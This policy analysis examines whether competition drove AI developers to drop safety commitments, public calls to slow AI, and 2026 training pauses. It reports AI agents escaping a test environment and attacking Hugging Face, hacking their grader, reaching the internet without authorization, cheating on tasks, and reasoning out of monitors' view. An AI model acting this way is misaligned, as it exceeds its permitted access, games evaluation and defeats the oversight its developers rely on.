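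OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI also said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

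OpenAI's argument is the weaker one. If a company finds its own rule unclear, SB 53 lets it rewrite the rule before a release. OpenAI instead explained the rule in the same report that announced the model, which left the impression that it had chosen the interpretation to fit the release.

The next accusation concerned a clearly worded commitment. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had said it would assign risk tiers to each new model, including one for loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said includes no assessment of loss of control. The omission looked especially bad because OpenAI's models had already broken out of a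 test environment in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accused it of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). These were still allegations in early December. The suit concerns the summer's hacking incidents, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models, a stage before the hurried launches that most accounts of competition describe.

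### What each explanation predicts

People have offered at least six explanations for the failures, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition | Companies weaken promises that cost them time or sales, especially after a rival's launch or when they are behind |
| Changed beliefs about risk | Companies relax rules where new evidence is reassuring and tighten them where it is alarming, whatever rivals do |
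| Investors | Companies weaken expensive promises when they need money, even without a strong rival |
| Government hostility to regulation | Companies weaken promises at about the same time, after politics changes, and do better where a law applies |
| Vague promises | Companies argue over unclear wording but keep precise promises |
| Poor management | Companies miss cheap promises as well as expensive ones, and the same companies keep missing them |

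Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure. For example, investors may demand speed because they fear a rival will win.

Comparing how much each promise would cost to keep is a fairly good way to test whether competition explains the failures. A promise to pause could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, and all four companies singled out in the index have retreated from theirs. Either competition or dependence on investors could explain this. But Google and Meta, which fund their AI work largely from their other businesses, retreated too, so a need for outside money can't be the whole explanation.

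Developers don't seem to have retreated from their commitments because they came to see their models as less dangerous. OpenAI gave its models higher danger ratings in 2026 than ever before, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic did change its mind about whether a unilateral pause would help, but because of what rivals would do in the meantime.

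Competition is a poor explanation for failures to keep commitments that would have taken little work. OpenAI could have added the risk tiers to a system card with at most a few days' delay to a launch, unless it had not done the assessments. Even a company as small as Mistral could have written some kind of framework in two years. These failures look more like poor management or a lack of interest, though a company in a hurry is also more likely to forget documentation.

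Vague wording in commitments explains some disputes, including the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, and helps companies defend themselves afterward. But xAI set a precise numerical limit on lying and exceeded it within a week.

### Companies in the same market

If competitive pressure largely determined how careful companies are, those that depend most on selling AI should do worst. December 2026 test results from the security company Gray Swan allow another comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

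| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Cheating by its agents, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 76.7% | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | did not sign | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most exposed to a rival's launch, yet they have the best results in every column. xAI, which depends less on selling models, has some of the worst. Companies evidently have a lot of freedom in how careful they are under similar pressure. Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so decisions about a particular product can matter as much as the market.

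Cheating rates measure how models behave, and no company in the table promised a particular rate. Companies that publish a lot score higher in both of the other columns, so those columns aren't independent. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have started with higher standards, in which case competition could have lowered those standards and still left them ahead of everyone else.

Companies outside the race did not do better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the leading American developers, averaged 74.4% on the White House commitments. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%, although many of them sell software or chips and do little to advance the most capable models. Wang and colleagues thought some of the promises made little sense for such companies, which would explain part of the gap.

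### Before and after a launch

Comparing one company before and after a rival's launch avoids many of these problems, because the company's owners, managers and products stay much the same. Google's change from withholding LaMDA to releasing Bard is the best example. Google had the same chief executive throughout, no new government had taken office, and nobody had shown that chatbots had become more accurate. Changed beliefs may still have contributed to the decision. Millions of people had forgiven ChatGPT's mistakes, which suggested that an unreliable chatbot would hurt Google's reputation less than its executives had feared.

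The changes to company frameworks in early 2025 are much harder to interpret. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety. Google's and Meta's conditional frameworks followed in February, and OpenAI's competitor clause in April. Competition and a less demanding government could each explain this sequence. The Paris deadline also helps explain why Google and Meta published when they did. Anthropic had already widened its own competitor clause in October 2024, so R1 and the new administration can't account for the whole trend.

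In February 2026, three disputed decisions came within three weeks: OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's update to Deep Think and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. In *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, Goldman (2026) called AI coding one of the most closely watched races in the industry, so OpenAI had a reason to hurry. But Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten a long policy in the 19 days after OpenAI's launch.

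Rivals' launches have also become so frequent that a commitment broken soon after one is weak evidence that the launch caused it. If rivals launched strong models at random times, on average once every three weeks, about 49% of broken commitments would fall within two weeks after a launch by chance alone. Showing an effect would require a dated list of broken commitments, with clearly more than 49% of them in those two-week periods. Evidence of what each company had planned before the launch would be stronger still.

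### With and without a lead

If competition explains the failures, companies should also be more careful when they are ahead. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety when it had a clear lead, and one week on tests for catastrophic dangers in GPT-4o when its rivals had largely caught up. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in 2026 when it was ahead in hacking ability. Both cases fit, but the companies may have had other reasons. By the time it tested GPT-4o, OpenAI had watched people use GPT-4 for a year without a catastrophe, and Mythos was unusually dangerous. There may be few better cases for now, since Stanford HAI found leading models nearly indistinguishable.

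OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence against a strong version of the claim, because the company kept at least part of an expensive commitment while in a close race. When the model seemed to have reached the "Critical" level in August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its AI development, as it had committed to do in its framework. It had less revenue than Anthropic and no secure lead. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused development in this way for safety reasons before. The pause may have come late, because several safety experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already seemed to be past the same threshold.

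The attack also seems to have changed OpenAI's position on regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company made this request in late August, though it had previously opposed the law. OpenAI faced as much competitive pressure as before, so an embarrassing accident and a state investigation apparently influenced this decision more than competition did. A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the request was less of a sacrifice.

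### What leaders' explanations are worth

Company leaders often say that competition forced them to abandon commitments, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did when the company dropped its promise to pause. Such statements are only weak evidence, because blaming rivals also excuses the leaders. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that competition caused a failure. If leaders would blame rivals 90% of the time when competition was the cause and 70% of the time when it wasn't, hearing them do so should raise the reader's estimate only to 56%.

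An embarrassing admission is better evidence because people are less likely to make one falsely. If leaders would make it 30% of the time when it was true and only 5% when it wasn't, a reader who was 50% confident it was true should become 86% confident after hearing it. Holden Karnofsky's remark that Anthropic's old policy created enormous pressure to find its models safe is closer to such an admission, but it also helped him defend the new policy.

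Denials need the same caution, because a company has obvious reasons to deny reacting in a panic. OpenAI's Fidji Simo, for example, said that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3. Even a statement made in advance can mislead, as Sam Altman's promise after R1 to bring releases forward may have done.

Predictions from outsiders avoid some of these problems. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They expected investors and suppliers of computing power to refuse to pay for restraint. Anthropic dropped its promise 19 months later, but the prediction would have come true under most of the six explanations, so its success does little to show which one is right.

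Written policies show more clearly that competition affects what companies promise. Several companies cite rivals' behavior in their frameworks as a reason to do less, and lawyers and executives presumably had to approve the wording. However, OpenAI did not use its competitor clause to defend GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued instead that the wording of its commitments was ambiguous, which let it maintain that it had met its requirements. Using the clause would have meant publicly admitting that it had lowered them.

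California's lawsuit could produce better evidence than any interview. If the state obtains OpenAI's schedules, test plans and internal messages, those records may show which safeguards staff requested, who rejected them and whether anyone mentioned a rival at the time.

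## Public calls to slow down

Some of the leaders who blame competition for their companies' decisions have also asked for a way out of it. Since 2023, executives, employees and campaigners have publicly called for slower AI development. Most of these people asked someone else to act, or offered to slow down only if everyone did. For each call, it is therefore useful to know who would have to do what, on what condition, and what the person making it gave up.

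### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

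| Statement | Company leaders who signed | Launches that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI | Stability AI's StableLM in April, xAI's Grok in November |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Anthropic's Claude 2 in July, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in November, Google's Gemini in December |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No head of a leading American developer | OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all in November |

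None of these launches broke a promise. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the pause letter came out, but StableLM and the first Grok were both weaker than GPT-4, so he and Mostaque stayed within the terms they had asked others to accept. Those terms barely restricted them, because neither was close to training a model that the letter covered. Altman didn't sign the letter, but he said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a pause might not have restricted OpenAI much either. Google was training Gemini by May.

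The extinction statement didn't call for any specific action, which is probably why three rivals could all sign it. The heads of the leading companies didn't sign the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on what several of them were trying to build.

### Two proposals in July 2026

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis published a plan asking the United States to create an AI standards body that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the most capable models became too dangerous. The body would also vet these models before release. It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight, and AI companies would pay for it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and the world wasn't ready for it. According to *Google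 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), he wanted technical experts to staff the body and regarded that summer's cybersecurity problems as an early warning.

Under the companies' own frameworks, each developer decides for itself whether a danger justifies a delay. Hassabis would give that decision to a body with no product to sell, and it would apply to all developers at once. Until that body exists, his plan requires nothing of Google, which would also lose less from an industry-wide slowdown than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has advertising income. For a while the plan looked likely to succeed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested on July 23 that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on something similar.

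The same month, employees of the frontier developers published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown, so that the option would exist, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

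The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Soon after publication, DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that no chief executive had signed, although OpenAI's X account had shared the statement. Amodei later signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence.

OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote beside his signature on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." He appears to be right, since no frontier developer has stopped. People sometimes summarize the statement as a broader claim that no company can slow down alone. That is too strong, because companies under pressure can still resist it for a while, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run.

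These employees risked little by signing, especially after some of their bosses had signed. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing anyway. He thought the statement would help create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Trust matters here, as it does in the two-company game, and a company may trust a rival more after learning that the rival's chief scientist shares its fears. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

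### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon wanted the industry to coordinate more and thought companies shouldn't settle safety questions in private.

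Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research. He estimated the danger at above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt," and his resignation makes the denial easy to believe. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere person wouldn't send. He left a company that was about to sell shares to the public, though people who leave such companies usually keep the shares they have already earned. But a costly signal shows only that someone believes what he says. The passages Fortune quoted discuss the companies' aims and the power of future systems, and don't mention any test that either company skipped. Hubinger's agreement may be better evidence about the danger, because he works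 on the problem directly and had no resignation to justify.

The warning had a quick political effect. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already pushing for a pause, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Other legislators urged the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI before the November midterm elections.

### Amodei's essay

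Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry, including his own company, to improve its models more slowly. By "pacing," he meant that companies should take long enough to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders should confirm they had. He did not mean that companies should halt training.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he thought this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, he was alarmed by what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought more capable agents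 with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He warned other companies not to treat this as only OpenAI's problem, since Anthropic and others had had similar, milder incidents.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

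Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in, and asked governments to require other companies to do the same. Any later agreement would need a way to confirm that a company had slowed down, which evaluators could provide. But a company can let evaluators in without slowing down.

The essay was a large change of position for Amodei. Earlier in 2026, he had written that even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable," because AI was too easy to build and authoritarian countries would continue developing it. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people significantly, so he wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are far more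 informative, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models became critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also called for developers and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Amodei asked for similar evaluators and common standards three and a half years later. Developers didn't need a deceptive model to start drafting the protocols, and laws and institutions take years to build. If developers had done this work in 2023, they would have had less to negotiate in 2026.

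### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. By evening, the leaders of his three main American rivals had all endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk endorsed it first, an hour after publication, with "Dario is right." Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but in 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for one.

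Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., writing that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI too would take in independent evaluators, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. and was more guarded, saying that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

These endorsements involved very different sacrifices. Altman made a specific promise, and that weekend he also said that safety work would delay OpenAI's share offering. Hassabis added nothing to his July plan. Musk promised nothing, and he had less to lose because SpaceXAI was, as he had told his staff, falling behind. He had also been behind in March 2023, when his AI company was two weeks old. A company that needs to catch up has reason to want its competitors to slow down, although in 2026 a slowdown might also have reduced the rent that Anthropic and Google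 pay SpaceX for its computers.

Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved had said which upcoming model would be delayed as a result. It was also unclear whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant.

### When a conditional call means something

Nearly all these calls were conditional on others slowing down too. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. Anthropic itself had argued, in a statement quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a pause by one company "would change who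 the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that was missing. The companies can't simply make a private deal either, because rivals who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law.

In the two-company game, a company can honestly say "We'll slow down if you will" when the penalty for rushing is in the middle range. If the penalty is lower, the promise isn't believable, because the company would be tempted to rush as soon as the other slowed down. A company that understood this and wanted a slowdown would ask for a law with serious penalties, and most of those who called for a slowdown in 2026 did ask for the government's help.

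An insincere company could also call for an industry-wide slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, and the company thinks there is a 2% chance that everyone else will agree to one. A promise to join then has an expected cost of $200 million. If the promise brings in more than that in goodwill, recruits or friendlier treatment from Congress, it is worth making even for a company that hopes the slowdown never happens. If the chance of agreement were 50%, the expected cost would be $5 billion, and few insincere companies would make the promise.

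Outsiders learn the most from a conditional call to slow down when the condition has a realistic chance of being met. A company that wants a slowdown has a reason to make the condition easier to meet. It can spell out what its rivals would have to do, let outsiders check its own conduct before its rivals do the same, and spend its lobbying money on a law that would bind it. By this standard, Amodei's offer on evaluators counts for something, as does Altman's, while Musk's three words count for very little.

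By September 12, the companies could not expect to be left alone if they didn't slow down. The midterms were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act, and Sanders was proposing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A company that expects rules anyway can gain by asking for mild ones. Asking for rules in September 2026 was therefore less of a sacrifice than it would have been a year earlier, though this doesn't show that the leaders were insincere.

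### The dare from David Sacks

David Sacks, a former Trump official and a prominent investor, answered the same night. He effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Trent made the same charge, writing that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat."

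The dare is too hard to be a good test of sincerity. A company that wants a joint slowdown may still refuse to go first, because it would lose customers and its rivals would carry on. A cynical company would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't show whether a company is sincere. Sacks also spent that Saturday promoting the argument that slowing down lets America's adversaries catch up, so if he believed it, he was daring the two companies to do something he thought was dangerous.

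A weaker version of his challenge is fair. Even a company that can't stop can delay something, and a delay of a few weeks would cost an insincere company real money. Anthropic has since announced some short delays.

The charge of regulatory capture can be partly tested, because a company trying to protect itself would normally want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. In a second essay in November, quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that a federal bill should set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from liability. OpenAI's record is more mixed, since it has lobbied both for relief from state AI laws and for a stronger one in California.

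### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be in charge of the slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic is winning the race, that every one of its proposals would benefit it, and that it will revise them if they hinder it. Karpf notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public," and Anthropic sold its shares in November as planned. He also compares the evaluators to Enron's auditors. He says banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them and can impose huge fines, but evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the salary will end up applying for jobs there.

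In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which supports Karpf's point about revision. But Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and said that coordination on pacing would need government support.

Whether a slowdown favors the leader depends on its design. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a rival's scores 90. If a rule lets every company improve by 5 points a month, Anthropic keeps its 10-point lead while the rule lasts. If the rule instead stops everyone at 100 until safety research catches up, a rival improving at that rate closes the gap in two months. Anthropic would have a selfish reason to want the first rule but would lose its lead under the second, so critics can learn more about its motives from the details of its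 proposals than from the fact that it made them.

Karpf would rather rely on the government, and repeats a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already be much more aggressive. That would give the decision to someone without a financial stake in the outcome. But governments may not be ready for it. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. A regulator that depends on the companies to explain what is happening would bring back some of the problem Karpf wants to avoid.

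### The objection about China

The Trump White House also pushed back on Amodei's essay, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). The administration has been keen to beat China, and the most common objection to any American slowdown is that Chinese companies wouldn't join it. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was similarly changing their mind.

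Amodei accepts part of this. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, American companies could jointly give up three and still be six months ahead. In November, he added that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees and mentions three bills that Amodei supports, including a Chip Security bill.

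That answers the claim that any slowdown would let China win the race. It also reveals a problem with Amodei's plan. He said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by his rule American companies can't slow down for a year unless they lead by more than a year. Without that lead, coordination among democracies can't provide enough time. The plan would then depend on an agreement with China, which he considers the hardest step to verify, or on slowing China down.

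### Whether pacing is enough

Some people who want a slowdown think Amodei asked for far too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than that. Contrary to Sacks, Lifland concludes that a short lead makes an agreement with China more urgent.

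His group also estimated how much time Amodei's more specific November ideas would provide. Under one of them, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
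| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland's group estimated that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these numbers are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, five months is much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially, which might be necessary to achieve the delay he wanted.

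Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic has a great deal to lose from reaching that conclusion, and would have to reach it under the kind of pressure that Holden Karnofsky described.

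## What happened when companies slowed down

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training once before Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026. It stopped again two weeks after his request, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout.

| Slowdown | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
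|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's Astra, from August 7 | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | The release, and internal work that fell short of new security rules | About four weeks until release | The safeguards its framework requires |
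| OpenAI, September | Another agent reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days at most | A confirmed fix and more attacks on its own defenses |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | No incident, according to Amodei | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face and several other services. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut it down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). It then stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the rest of the work case by case.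 For two weeks, it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it planned to release.

News reports disagree about when this pause happened. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI would pause some training, as if the pause was about to start. Kahn puts the two-week pause in late July, which fits better with OpenAI's post, which describes it in the past tense. Although that pause had ended by August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a lot of work on Astra were still on hold.

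The late disclosure matters because a rival can't match a pause it doesn't know about. Rivals did have a hint on August 5, when an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued during the pause. Some safety research apparently stopped, because it uses the same models and computers as everything else. OpenAI said it was moving that research into its new, more secure environments first.

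OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for much shorter pauses. If its monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is useful when companies are competing because nobody has to weigh a rival's launch against the alarm during those 30 minutes.

OpenAI delayed Astra for a different reason. The model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such a model even during development. The company continued the work on Astra that met the new security requirements and paused the rest.

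OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra about four weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported on September 8 that the rollout had begun days earlier. Outsiders can't tell how long the launch was delayed, if at all, because OpenAI had not announced a date. The delay was about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, but there was no delay if it had always planned to launch in early September.

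The delay also left one safety problem unsolved. On August 18 OpenAI had promised to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely, but when Astra came out, critics complained that it did more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who describes an apparent "massive jump in opaque reasoning ability," and the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who accuses OpenAI of giving up its best safety check to stay competitive, though Wiblin was guessing at the motive. A few more weeks of security work would not have made Astra write out more of its reasoning, so the length of a delay is weak evidence of whether the company has dealt with the most important danger.

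### Anthropic's August report

On August 14, four days before OpenAI explained its pauses, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company wrote that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this a bit of a script flip, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two.

OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, but they didn't have to escape, because staff had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic could reasonably think its problem was simpler to fix, but the mistake was still awkward for a company whose case depends on following its own safeguards.

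Anthropic was also judging itself under an easier rule, because it had dropped its promise to pause in February. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so Anthropic had a strong reason to conclude that it could continue. This doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong, but publishing it had very little downside for Anthropic, and OpenAI's pause gave Anthropic a chance to improve its position against OpenAI.

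Some outsiders thought OpenAI had less choice about pausing than it seemed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a real effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter tests in 2025. If a pause keeps researchers from leaving, that offsets part of what the company loses by pausing.

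### OpenAI's September pause

In mid-September Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He had to act on that statement after an agent in training got unauthorized access to the internet on September 20, despite the improvements OpenAI had announced in August.

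OpenAI stopped the affected run first. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It said it would restart after confirming the fix and attacking its own defenses again to look for other weaknesses. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company also expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

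Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of this pause as 11 days, from the day of the incident to October 1. OpenAI decided on the wider pause some time after the incident and announced it on September 25, so most of the paused work stopped for between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, which made the pause look more like a month.

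OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. In the October announcement, it said it had told its own AI agents to look for weaknesses, and they had found some in nearly all the services it had left connected during training. It said it had since fixed or restricted them. The day before, METR and another safety research group, Redwood Research, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. OpenAI may have fixed the worst of these before October 1.

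The restrictions have lasted longer than the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and plans to continue until it trusts its other safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. If working offline makes some kinds of training slower or less realistic, it could eventually set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did.

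### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic had already held back one finished product in 2026. In October, Amodei said the company had kept Mythos from the public for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic announced the model in April and released a safer version in June, so he was presumably counting from before the announcement.

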